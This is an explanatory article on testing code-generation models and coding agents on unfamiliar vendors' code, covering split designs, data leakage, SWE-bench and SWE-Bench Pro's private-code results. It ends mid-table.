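# Testing code-generation models on unfamiliar vendors and codebases

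## What it means to hold out a vendor's code

A code-generation model is a language model that writes or changes program code. Programmers use these models both on well-known open-source projects and on software that companies keep on their own servers. Anyone can download the code of the open-source projects, and it probably makes up much of the models' training data. A company therefore can't tell from a model's good record on those projects how often the model will make mistakes in the company's own software.

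A vendor-held-out evaluation tries to measure how well a model handles code from unfamiliar vendors. "Vendor" here means the organisation whose software the model writes or changes, while "AI developer" means the company that makes the model. The evaluator chooses some vendors, keeps all of their code out of training, tuning and prompt design, and then tests the model only on their code. *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues, 2023) traces the concern behind this method to the late 2000s, when researchers began to report that statistical models did poorly on software systems that were new to them.

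### Scoring by tests

A codebase is all the source code of one project. It usually sits in one repository, which also records every past change. Older evaluations gave a model a description and asked for a single function. Many current ones test coding agents, which are code-generation models that can read files, run commands and edit a codebase over many steps. An agent needs a program called a harness to give it the task, supply its tools and limit its turns and budget. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

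*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), on which much later work builds, collects bug reports and feature requests from the code-hosting site GitHub, along with the changes that resolved them. The model receives the text of a report and the codebase as it stood before the change, on average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to alter. The evaluator applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that existing features still work. The task counts as resolved only if all of them pass.

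The resolve rate is the share of tasks that a model resolves, and the error rate is one minus that share. An error rate of 40% means that 40% of the tasks ended with a failed test. A patch that fails because of one wrong line counts the same as no patch. An agent may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so careful evaluators run several attempts. Errors in the benchmark itself cause some failures. The research institute Epoch AI documents its runs of a 500-task subset on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which marks the benchmark as flawed and cites an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of its tasks contain errors.

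### One small dataset, three splits

Suppose three vendors, Arden, Brook and Calder, have two projects each, with 100 functions per project. An evaluator wants about 400 functions for training and 200 for testing. A random split assigns each function to one of the two sets at random, a project-held-out split keeps each project's functions in the same set, and a vendor-held-out split keeps all of a vendor's functions in the same set.

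| Project | Random split | Project-held-out split | Vendor-held-out split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden, pump controller | about 67 training, 33 test | training | test |
| Arden, service tool | about 67 training, 33 test | test | test |
| Brook, billing server | about 67 training, 33 test | training | training |
| Brook, phone app | about 67 training, 33 test | test | training |
| Calder, signal simulator | about 67 training, 33 test | training | training |
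| Calder, timetable editor | about 67 training, 33 test | training | training |

One function in Arden's service tool converts a flow rate into a motor speed. It calls an in-house unit-conversion library that Arden uses in both products. The function's name starts with Arden's usual prefix. The engineer who wrote the function also worked on the pump controller and left a slightly older copy of it there.

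If the random split puts this function in the test set, about two thirds of the functions around it are in the training set. The model may have learned from code that calls the function, which reveals its name and arguments, as well as from the older copy and dozens of other uses of the library. *code2seq* (2018) describes this leak in a dataset that earlier work had split by file. Method names, and often duplicates, appeared in other files of the same project. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), which tried to predict how long lines of code survive, reports the same problem at a finer scale. Much of its early apparent accuracy came from having lines of the same commit (one recorded change) in both the training and test sets.

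The project-held-out split removes the callers and the neighbours from training, but it leaves in the pump controller, along with the older copy, the prefix, the engineer's habits and the internal library. The library may well matter most. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs*, argue that correct code in an unfamiliar codebase often depends on knowing how its components should work together, and that looking up the source does not reliably provide this knowledge. A split by project holds out a whole vendor only by chance. Of the fifteen ways to pick two of these six projects, three pick both from the same vendor. Arakelyan and colleagues found the same problem in CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions with their descriptions. Its creators had split it by project, so the same organisation could appear in both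 training and test data, and the overlapping organisations had to be removed.

The vendor-held-out split removes both Arden products from the training set. Leakage is then possible only through something that vendors share, such as an open-source file that Arden and Brook both copied or a contractor who worked for both. During the test, the model may still open and read Arden's files, including the internal library, as a newly hired programmer would. Holding out the vendor only ensures that the model is reading them for the first time.

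The right split depends on how the model will be used. *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization* (2019) calls it unrealistic to train on functions from the test projects, and strongly advises against any such leakage. This is sound advice for a model that will be used on new projects. But if Arden fine-tunes a model on its own repositories to build its next product, the training data will include Arden's library and reflect its coding habits. A test that holds out one Arden project is then closer to the model's actual use than a test that holds out all of Arden's code.

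### Building the split

The work goes in this order.

1. Identify the owner of each repository. Arakelyan and colleagues read the organisation from the file path in the dataset, which yielded 9,737 organisations in the JavaScript training data alone. A path gives the name of an account, however, and an account is not always an owner. A company may publish under several accounts, and an employee may keep a work project under a private one. Copyright notices and the e-mail domains of contributors help to settle such cases.

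2. Merge subsidiaries and forks. A company and the firms it has bought count as one owner if they share code or staff. A fork is a copy of a repository that somebody develops separately; it carries a new account name and nearly the same code. Merging every owner who has forked a popular project would soon tie hundreds of vendors into one block, so it is often better to drop the forked repository and keep the owners apart.

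3. Remove near-duplicates across owners. This step matters because copying is so common: *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) cites a large study in which more than half of all files appeared in more than one open-source project. The usual method, which *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* (2021) writes out as a formula, compares the test samples with everything that served for training and deletes the matches from the test side. Comparing repository names is cheaper and weaker. *MindForge* (2026) checked the 562 repositories behind its training environments against those behind its benchmarks and found five in common, which accounted for 17 test tasks. A check of that kind cannot find a file that someone copied into a repository with another name.

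4. Assign whole owners to the test set, by lot, and set aside a few more for development work. Exceptions undo the design. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) splits one of its test suites by repository but divides the largest, nearly half the suite, across both sides; 47 of the 109 held-out code-generation tasks then come from a repository that was also in training. (The paper gives both counts, so a reader can separate them.) Size limits have a price as well. Arakelyan and colleagues needed at least 96 functions per organisation, and only eight organisations in the test data had that many.

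5. Freeze the prompts and the harness before anyone looks at a test result. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. A vendor tested before such a change and another tested after it would differ for reasons that have nothing to do with their code. The freeze should cover network access and repository history too, since an agent that can reach either may simply find the human fix. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark that includes private company code, gave every model the same prompt and at most 50 turns.

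6. Report the number of tasks and the resolve rate for each vendor, next to any overall figure.

### Counting tasks and counting projects

People tend to skip the reporting step, and the original SWE-bench shows what they lose. It has 2,294 tasks, which sounds like a broad sample of software. Jimenez and colleagues began with some 90,000 proposed changes, kept those that had settled a reported issue and touched the test files, and then dropped those whose tests did not run or did not go from failing to passing. All of the tasks come from 12 popular Python projects, and the filters left very unequal shares:

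| Project | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Django | 850 |
| SymPy | 386 |
| scikit-learn | 229 |
| Sphinx | 187 |
| Matplotlib | 184 |
| pytest | 119 |
| xarray | 110 |
| Astropy | 95 |
| Pylint | 57 |
| Requests | 44 |
| seaborn | 22 |
| Flask | 11 |

Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 37% of the tasks, and the three largest projects together supply 64%. The imbalance is greater in the Verified subset, where 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django and one comes from Flask (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

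A hypothetical model resolves 80% of the Django tasks and 40% of the tasks in each of the other eleven projects. Its resolve rate is 55% pooled over all tasks and 43% averaged over projects. For someone about to use the model on a thirteenth project, the 43% average is more useful than the pooled rate, and the most useful fact is that the model resolved 40% of tasks in eleven of the twelve projects. Adding another thousand Django tasks would make the pooled rate more precise but provide no new information about any other codebase. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* draws the same lesson from its own data and recommends that authors count projects instead of lines. Estimating how uncertain a result from few vendors remains is a separate statistical question.

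The twelve projects are also not entirely independent of one another, although each repository sits under a different account name. For example, seaborn draws its charts through Matplotlib, so its code is full of calls to another project in the set. Newer benchmarks spread their tasks across more repositories. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, but they come from 91 repositories.

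### Three senses of "unseen"

A vendor's code can reach a coding agent in several ways, and authors who call a codebase unseen often mean that they have blocked only one of them.

The code may be held out of the data used to choose the prompts and harness. This step is easy to overlook because no model weights change, but a team that tries ten prompts on Arden's tasks and keeps the best has fitted its agent to Arden. Trivedy, in *Better Harness*, a blog post from the agent-tools company LangChain, calls such evaluations "training data for agents" and uses them to improve a harness automatically. *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* applied the stricter rule to an earlier generation of models, counting samples that had helped set training options as used for training. She, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence*, call the general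 fault data snooping and include in it using one project for both training and testing.

The code may instead be absent from fine-tuning, the later and narrower training that adapts a model to a task. Whoever does the fine-tuning can guarantee this. Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 repositories, none of which appears in SWE-bench. They started from CodeLlama, which had already been trained on code, so they could guarantee only that the SWE-bench repositories were absent from their own fine-tuning data.

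Most readers will take "unseen" to mean absent from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. An outsider can rarely establish this for a closed model, because the direct method is to search the training data, which the AI developer does not publish. Arakelyan and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they could not be sure whether OpenAI's Codex had trained on the dataset they tested it with. Disclosure has not improved much since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they make public, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports poor scores on data in all three editions.

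Outsiders therefore argue from indirect evidence. Ou and colleagues built a benchmark from four projects that appeared on GitHub in or after March 2025, later than the stated end of the training data of three models they tested. For two others, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and Qwen3-Coder-480B, no such date was public, so they inferred it from release dates and low scores. The dates are decent evidence, although a repository can be younger than the code in it. The low scores are weaker evidence, because difficult code produces them too. Later in the study, they train models on the source of the same four projects, so the code is no longer unseen. For DeepSWE, people write new tasks and solutions that never enter the public projects. This keeps the answers out of training data, but the surrounding codebases are still public.

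Deng and colleagues chose public repositories under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source, expecting AI developers to avoid such code for legal reasons. This makes the code less likely to be in a model's training data but cannot rule it out. They also bought private repositories from startups. This is about the best evidence an outsider can get that a model has not seen the code, since there is no public copy for a web crawler to collect. It still depends on the vendor's word that the code never leaked and that no employee pasted it into a service that trains on user input. For public code, *PolyCodeEval* (2026) seems right to present its results as measurements on public repositories and to warn against reading them as contamination-free estimates of how a model generalises.

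## Experiments that split the same code in different ways

Outsiders usually can't find out what a closed model was trained on, but they can train a smaller model themselves or choose which examples to put in a larger model's prompt. Several groups of researchers have done this to compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar code. They keep the test code the same, or nearly the same, and change only whether the training or prompt examples include code from the test organisation or project. The difference between the two scores estimates how much unfamiliarity lowers the model's score.

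Most of these experiments are old by the standards of the field. Those from before 2025 used models far weaker than current ones, so their designs are more useful today than their scores.

### Early results on defects and comments

*Cross-project defect prediction*, which Zimmermann and four colleagues published in 2009, studies defect predictors rather than code-generation models. A defect predictor is a statistical model that predicts which parts of a program contain bugs, using figures such as how complex each part is and how often programmers have changed it. The researchers had 28 datasets from 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer and the Eclipse programming tool. They trained a predictor on one dataset and tested it on another, in 622 combinations.

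They judged each predictor by its precision (the share of flagged parts that have defects), recall (the share of defective parts that it flags) and accuracy (the share of all its predictions that are right). A combination succeeded if all three were above 0.75. Only 21 of the 622 combinations (3.4%) succeeded, although predictors that stayed within one project could reach a precision and recall of about 80%. Success in predicting from one project to another did not imply success in the reverse direction. A predictor trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, while one trained on Internet Explorer found 4% of those in Firefox.

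The group also looked at which differences between two projects mattered. When the projects came from different companies, precision was lower, but recall and accuracy did not change significantly. The drop in precision is hard to attribute to the company itself, because Microsoft's projects also differed from most of the others in programming language, operating system and whether the source was open.

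*Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* made a similar comparison for neural networks that write comments and method names for Java code. Its results for comments use BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how much of a generated text's wording also occurs in a human-written text. BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares of generated single words and runs of two, three and four words that match, with a penalty for output that is too short. Scores range from 0 to 100.

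Suppose an engineer at Arden, the pump maker in the earlier example, described a function as "returns the flow rate in litres per minute", and a model wrote "returns the pump speed in litres per minute". The model's description is wrong, but its BLEU score is about 41 because it matches six of the eight words, four of the seven two-word sequences, two of the six three-word sequences and one of the five four-word sequences. A correct description, "gives how many litres the pump moves each minute", shares no two-word sequence with the engineer's version. It scores zero, or slightly more in versions of BLEU that adjust for sequence lengths with no matches.

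The study trained each network twice, on 50,879 examples from a random split and on the same number from a project-held-out split, and tested it on 3,362 functions that both splits had set aside. The best network scored 58.1 BLEU with the random split and 14.1 with the project-held-out split. It reproduced the human comment exactly in 41.1% of cases with the random split and 1.7% with the other. These gaps appeared even though the researchers had removed test functions that exactly duplicated training functions.

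They also tried a split by time, training on code from before 2019 and testing on code from 2020. On another set of shared test functions, the same network scored 56.1 BLEU after training on older code from all the projects and 14.3 after training on other projects only. These networks' scores therefore dropped a great deal on new projects but rather little on newer code from projects they had trained on.

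The split even changed which network looked better. Code2Vec names a method by picking a whole name from its training data, while Code2Seq assembles a name from smaller pieces. With the random split, Code2Vec had a precision of 59.3% and Code2Seq 52.6%. With the project-held-out split, the figures were 18.9% and 39.8%. Someone choosing between them for a new project based on the random split would have picked the less precise one. Of the 18 papers the study reviewed, 15 used random splits.

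All these networks learned from about 50,000 examples alone. A model already trained on millions of files would probably show a smaller drop in performance on a new project, because it has learned from much more code.

### Examples from inside and outside an organisation

Arakelyan and colleagues (2023) tested models of that kind on code split by organisation, which few others have done. (CodeS, a 2022 benchmark, splits by author, time or syntax.) They grouped the JavaScript functions in CodeSearchNet in three ways, by organisation, by project and by folder. After removing overlaps with the training data and groups that were too small, they had eight organisations, fifteen projects and ten folders to test on.

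The researchers randomly split each group's functions into three sets: up to 32 for adapting the model, at least 32 for choosing settings and at least 32 for testing. They repeated the split with five random seeds. The model then received a few worked examples, either from the same group as the test functions or from elsewhere. If Arden were one of the eight organisations, the model would see either 32 of Arden's functions with their descriptions or 32 from unrelated vendors, and then work on other Arden functions. The score with Arden's examples serves as a proxy for the score of a model that already knows Arden's code.

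The two most important models here are CodeT5 and Codex. CodeT5 has about 700 million parameters, which is small enough for researchers to fine-tune, so the examples changed its weights. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, received up to eight examples in its prompt. Each model had to write a one-line description of a function (summarisation) and write a function from its description (generation).

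The researchers scored the descriptions with BLEU and the functions with CodeBLEU. CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four scores: ordinary BLEU, a version of BLEU that gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords, a comparison of the generated and reference functions' syntax trees, and a comparison of how values pass between their variables. CodeBLEU doesn't run the code, so a function with one wrong comparison sign can score very well, and a correct function that takes another approach can score badly. Arakelyan and colleagues cite evidence that CodeBLEU can disagree with human judgement.

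In each cell of the table, the first number is the score with examples from the same group and the second is the score with examples from elsewhere.

| Model and task | By organisation | By project | By folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, summaries, 32 examples (BLEU) | 17.65 / 6.27 | 16.82 / 5.79 | 18.31 / 5.02 |
| CodeT5, generation, 32 examples (CodeBLEU) | 16.43 / 14.44 | 18.62 / 14.67 | 16.13 / 15.15 |
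| Codex, summaries, 8 examples (BLEU) | 20.72 / 6.73 | 19.00 / 6.84 | 20.34 / 7.17 |
| Codex, generation, 8 examples (CodeBLEU) | 23.87 / 16.82 | 24.64 / 17.47 | 25.73 / 16.82 |

Examples from the test organisation nearly tripled the scores for summaries. They raised generation scores less, by about 42% for Codex and 14% for CodeT5. The researchers call the CodeT5 difference next to negligible, and suggest that generation was so hard for this model that its score had little room to drop with other examples. That interpretation depends on the metric. When they scored the same output with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share, CodeT5 reached 16.94 with the organisation's own examples and 10.68 with others, a difference of 59%.

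The gap in summaries is probably in large part a matter of style. With an instruction and no examples, Codex scored 1.61 BLEU at the organisation level. The score was probably this low because Codex's descriptions were longer than the organisation's or had a different form, not because it understood almost none of the functions. Eight local examples probably showed it how the organisation writes its descriptions. The gap matters to a company that wants comments in its house style, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would make mistakes in the company's code.

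A small gap can also mislead. ChatGPT, the third model in the study, scored 7.54 BLEU on summaries with the organisation's examples and 6.48 with others. The researchers read its output and found that it often declined to answer when the input was vague or noisy. Those refusals scored zero in both conditions, which narrowed the gap between the two averages.

The researchers could not rule out that Codex had been trained on CodeSearchNet. If it had, the measured gap may be smaller than the gap for private code. Eight organisations are also a very small sample for judging others, particularly as the size limit favoured large ones.

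The table does not clearly show that a change of organisation does more harm than a change of project or folder. For Codex, the generation gap is 7.05 points by organisation, 7.17 by project and 8.91 by folder. The folder gap is also the largest for CodeT5 summaries. One possible reason is that the researchers divided each organisation's functions at random, so an example from the same organisation may well come from the same project as the test function, or even the same file. The organisation-level result therefore mixes the value of knowing a vendor's habits with the value of knowing one project.

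To separate them, a third condition would give the model examples from Arden's service tool and test it on Arden's pump controller. Its score would fall between the other two. If it came close to the score with pump-controller examples, a vendor-held-out split would measure something that a project-held-out split misses. Arakelyan and colleagues did not run this condition, so their experiment supports testing on new code but doesn't show whether evaluators must hold out whole vendors.

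### Adapting with similar code from elsewhere

A new vendor may have no labelled examples, so the researchers instead used similar functions from the training data, which contained nothing from the test organisations. To find the training functions most similar to each test function, they used CodeT5 to turn each function into a list of numbers and compared the lists. They then fine-tuned CodeT5 on the 4, 8 or 32 closest matches per test function, or put the closest 4 or 8 in Codex's prompt.

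For summaries, 4 or 8 retrieved examples did about as well as 8 examples from the test organisation, and sometimes better. For generation with CodeT5, retrieved examples could beat even 32 from that organisation. At the project level, Codex's summaries scored 6.84 BLEU with random examples, 19.00 with examples from the test project, and about 21.5 with the eight nearest matches from other projects. Other training methods, without any examples for the new organisation, did not close the gap.

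The comparison somewhat favours retrieval for CodeT5, because four matches for each of 32 test functions give up to 128 training examples, against 8 or 32 local ones. More seriously, according to the paper's appendix, some retrieved functions were near-duplicates of test functions, so a model could produce almost exactly the right answer by copying. The researchers had removed the test organisations from the training data, but not copies of their code under other owners' names. Part of the improvement from retrieval may therefore come from leakage. When the researchers took the test functions from a different dataset, The Vault, retrieval helped less, even though both datasets came from GitHub.

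Codex's summaries also scored about eight BLEU points lower when its examples came from a pool for the whole project rather than from a separate search for each function. CodeT5 was less sensitive to pooling. Compared with a separate copy of the model for each organisation, a single copy fine-tuned on four matches per function for all eight organisations together scored 4.74 BLEU points lower on summaries and only 0.19 CodeBLEU points lower on generation.

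Current coding agents do something similar when they search a repository before editing it, except that they find the vendor's own code. This puts them closer to the condition with local examples, which is a reason to expect smaller gaps now than in 2023. Searching would not help with conventions that the repository doesn't show.

### Detecting vulnerabilities

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, July 2026) compares splits on a different task, classifying Java methods as vulnerable or not. The benchmark contains 30,637 methods from more than 700 projects, and 5,281 of the methods contain a publicly reported security flaw. Szolnoki and Antal fine-tuned four small models on this task under several splits.

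They report F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. If 200 methods are vulnerable and a detector flags 100 methods, 50 of them correctly, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.33. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector can't get a high score by flagging only a few obvious cases.

| Model | Random split | Project-held-out split | Split by date |
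|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 |
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 |

UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT lost a third and a quarter of their F1 when the test projects were new. UniXcoder's remaining 0.298 is less than it seems. About 17% of the methods in the collection are vulnerable, and if the test set has the same share, a detector that flagged every single method would have an F1 of 0.29. (A correlation measure in the paper does put UniXcoder somewhat above chance.)

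CodeBERT scored zero because it labelled every method in the new projects as safe. None reached the default cut-off of 50% confidence. The model still ranked the methods by how suspicious they looked about as well as UniXcoder did, so a lower cut-off would have given it a better score. But a project team using such a detector with its default settings would have received no warnings.

Szolnoki and Antal write that their results reproduce a drop of 15 to 40 points that an earlier study found for C and C++. Their scores also dropped, but only DeepSeek-Coder's loss of 27.9 points falls inside that range. UniXcoder lost 14.8 points, GraphCodeBERT 8.7 and CodeBERT 42.2. Each split also has its own test set, so some of the difference may come from how hard the methods in each set are.

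These drops are probably not good evidence about frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. Szolnoki and Antal ran eight larger models, without fine-tuning, on 200 methods from the project-held-out test set. GPT-4o scored 0.419 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.416, both higher than any small model's score on the full test set. There is no random-split score for comparison, and one would not have been very informative. The larger models were not trained on the benchmark's training set, so moving a project into or out of it could not change their familiarity with that project. Any familiarity came from pretraining.

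The small detectors also learned the task itself from the benchmark. A detector can learn, for example, that methods with certain project-specific names tend to be vulnerable, which is useless in another project. A frontier model that writes code has no such training set to learn shortcuts from, and it may be able to read the surrounding files. But its task is harder, because it must call the vendor's functions by their right names and in the right order, rather than just answer yes or no. We therefore can't tell from the detection results whether the loss on unfamiliar code would be smaller or larger for generation.

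### Newer models that write code

The closest recent match to a vendor-held-out experiment is a study of code completion. In *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) trained models from scratch on more than 2,000 open-source Java projects, leaving out all Apache code for one set of models and all Spring code for another. They then trained copies of these models further on older code from the organisation that had been left out. To test the models, they hid the last few tokens (words or symbols) of lines that the organisation's developers had added later, and checked whether the models restored them exactly.

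Both versions were tested on the same items. With a model of 60 million parameters, training on the organisation's code produced statistically significant improvements for 64% of 136 developers and a significant decline for one. With 750 million parameters, results improved for 14 of 20 developers and declined for none. Training the small baseline on the same amount of extra code from other organisations showed that the improvement did not come merely from more data. After training on the organisation's code, the small model performed as well as the general model more than ten times its size.

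They repeated the test with Code Llama, a public model with seven billion parameters that had very probably already trained on Apache and Spring code. More training on that code still helped 11 of 20 developers. Including a vendor's code in a huge training set evidently doesn't ensure that a model learns it well, so the distinction between seen and unseen code is less sharp than the name of the split suggests.

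Giagnorio and colleagues studied only two organisations. One of them, Apache, is a foundation that hosts many separate projects, so its code may have less of a house style than a company's. The extra training data could also include older code from the projects in the test, so the effect of the vendor can't be separated from the effect of the project, as in the 2023 experiment. The models are also far smaller than current ones.

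Two experiments with coding agents test whether the agents' code works, but both vary the project rather than the vendor. *SWE-smith* (2025) compares two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one trained on 700 examples of work on the mathematics library SymPy and the other on 700 examples from 100 repositories. On a set of later SymPy tasks, the SymPy copy resolved 21.2% and the general copy 13.6%, but the set had only 22 tasks, so the difference is fewer than two tasks.

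Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained a 32-billion-parameter agent on varying mixtures of Django-specific and general examples. They made the Django examples by having a stronger model, the teacher, carry out invented changes to Django's code. With 8,000 of these, the agent matched its teacher on the Django tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Using only general examples, it fell short even with twice as many. These results are better evidence than the text-similarity scores because they measure working code, but they cover only one codebase, which is very well known. Shen and colleagues expect the same benefit for private code, which seems plausible but still needs testing.

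Not every study finds a drop in performance on unfamiliar code. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) summarises a study in which language models wrote whole Python classes for real projects. The models' performance was statistically indistinguishable between repositories they had seen and those they had not. The paper concludes that this rules out memorisation as an explanation, which is too strong, because a study can fail to detect a difference that exists. But the result does count against assuming that language models always perform much worse when writing code for an unfamiliar project.

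A brief search in October 2026 found no experiment that re-splits code by vendor and tests a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. There may be one, but such experiments are probably rare because holding a vendor out of pretraining means training the model again without that vendor's code, which only an AI developer could do at frontier scale. The 2023 design is much easier to run because it only requires choosing examples for the prompt. A researcher could repeat it with a current agent, add examples from the vendor's other projects as a third condition, and use the vendor's own tests to check which changes work. Recent work on frontier models has instead tested them on private company code, which changes the tasks as well as the model's familiarity with them.

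## SWE-Bench Pro and its private company codebases

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, tests coding agents on public projects and private company code. Its tasks have the same form and pass-or-fail scoring as SWE-bench's. Deng and colleagues divide the 1,865 tasks into three sets.

| Set | Codebases | Tasks | Average per codebase | Is the code public? | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
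| Public | 11 | 731 | 66 | yes | yes |
| Held-out | 12 | 858 | 72 | yes | no |
| Private | 18 | 276 | 15 | no | no |

Scale chose copyleft code for the public and held-out sets, and private code for the third set, to make it less likely that models had trained on the code. The private codebases came from companies Scale had acquired, startups its employees had founded, and purchases through data partners. Because Scale used the codebases it could get, they may not resemble those of larger or older companies.

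Deng and colleagues write that each codebase supplies at least 50 tasks. That can't be true of the private set, which averages about 15 tasks per codebase. A resolve rate for any one of these companies would therefore be very imprecise.

Scale publishes results for the public and private sets and keeps the held-out set as a check for overfitting. If AI developers tuned their models to the published tasks, scores would rise on the public set but much less on the held-out set. Held-out scores would also help explain a drop on private code, because the held-out set combines public code with unpublished tasks. If a model did equally well on the public and held-out sets but worse on the private set, exposure to the published tasks could not explain the drop, and the cause would probably be the private codebases or the difficulty of their tasks. But Deng and colleagues don't plan to put held-out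 results on their public leaderboards, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

### How Scale makes a task

The original SWE-bench started from issue reports on GitHub. Scale starts from a project's commit history, which also works for a company that has never published an issue report. Its staff look for two consecutive commits where the second fixes a bug or adds a feature and adds or changes tests. They set aside the changes to the test files and keep the rest, the human programmer's own fix, as the reference solution. As in SWE-bench, the new tests must fail before the fix and pass after it.

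Software engineers then build a container, which packages the code with everything it needs to run. They run the tests three times and drop any that don't pass all three times. Reviewers remove new tests that are too broad or irrelevant to the task. Scale leaves out small edits, so the reference solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two lines changed.

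Commit messages are often too short or disorganised to serve as instructions, so people at Scale write a fuller description. In one public task, the agent has to make Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, look up missing details in Google Books. A problem statement explains what the feature is for. A list of requirements adds details that the tests check and the agent could not guess, such as the name of a new function. Another requirement is that the program should log a warning and skip a book if Google Books returns several matches for it. Some tasks have a third part, the interface, which lists the functions and classes that the tests will call.

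When Deng and colleagues gave the agents only the problem statements, without these additions, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, for example because a function has a different name. The benchmark's error rates therefore apply to tasks specified in detail by someone who had the tests at hand. An engineer who types two sentences into a coding agent gives it much less detail, but can also accept a good solution that the tests would reject.

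### The first results

In their September 2025 launch post, Deng and colleagues reported that the two strongest models scored lower on private code than on public code. Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the private set, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. All the models ran in SWE-Agent, an established harness for coding agents. Morph, a company that sells models and tools for coding agents, copied Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026, and its page lists private scores for three weaker models.

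| Model | Public set | Private set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 ± 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 ± 2.7 |

The margins in the last column follow from the number of tasks. If a model resolves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Opus 4.1, this gives 3.0 points on the 731 public tasks and 4.5 points on the 276 private ones. Because the two sets contain different tasks, the margin of the difference is √(3.0² + 4.5²), or 5.4 points. The drop for Opus 4.1 is smaller than that, so these results alone can't rule out that the model does equally well on both sets.

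Only GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 have drops larger than their margins. All five models did worse on private code, but they attempted the same 276 private tasks, so their results are not independent. If those tasks happen to be harder than the public ones, they would lower all five scores.

(GPT-5's public score varies slightly between Scale's own accounts. The launch post has both 23.1% and 23.3%, and the paper adds a run at a higher reasoning setting that reached 25.9%. If the private run used the higher setting, the drop would be 11 points.)

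### A misleading pair for Claude Sonnet 4

Morph's table lists Sonnet 4 at 9.1% on the private tasks and 42.7% on the public ones, a gap of almost 34 points, but the two runs had different limits. Deng and colleagues explain in a note in their code repository, dated 3 October 2025, that the paper's runs stopped at 50 turns and $2 per task. A turn is one step in which the agent issues a command and receives the result. They then reran the public tasks with higher limits, and the 42.7% comes from their results page for those runs.

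| Sonnet 4 run | Turn limit | Cost limit | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set, in the paper | 50 | $2 | 17.6% |
| Public set, rerun | 250 | none | 42.7% |
| Private set, in the paper | 50 | $2 | 9.1% |

The higher limits raised the score on the same public tasks by 25.1 points. Under the lower limits, the score was 8.5 points lower on private tasks than on public ones. The limits therefore account for about three quarters of the apparent drop.

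There is no published run of Sonnet 4 on the private set with 250 turns. Its score would probably be well above 9.1%, since an agent is most likely to run out of turns on long tasks. If the higher limits added 25 points, as they did on the public set, the gap between the two sets would stay at 8.5 points. If they instead multiplied the score by the same factor as on the public set, it would rise to only 22%, and the gap would grow to about 20 points. The published runs don't show which estimate is closer.

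Morph's comparison for GPT-5 has the same problem, because it sets a score of 14.9% on private code beside a later public score of 41.8%. Even Deng and colleagues' plain-language summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning contrasts under 45% on public tasks with under 20% on private ones. Those bounds are consistent with the scores from the long public runs and the short private runs.

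Some later rows on Morph's page also show large drops from the public set to the private set. Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 45.9% to 23.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro falls from 43.3% to 18.0%. Morph doesn't give the turn limits for the private rows, so different settings may explain part of these drops.

### Four pairs on the same harness

In 2026, Scale made better comparisons possible by testing newer models on both sets with mini-swe-agent, a simpler harness in which the model uses ordinary shell commands. According to Deng and colleagues' code repository, mini-swe-agent's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are comparable to SWE-Agent's. The public scores below come from Scale's leaderboard, while the private scores are second-hand, from Morph's copy.

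| Model | Public set | Private set | Drop in points | Range of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
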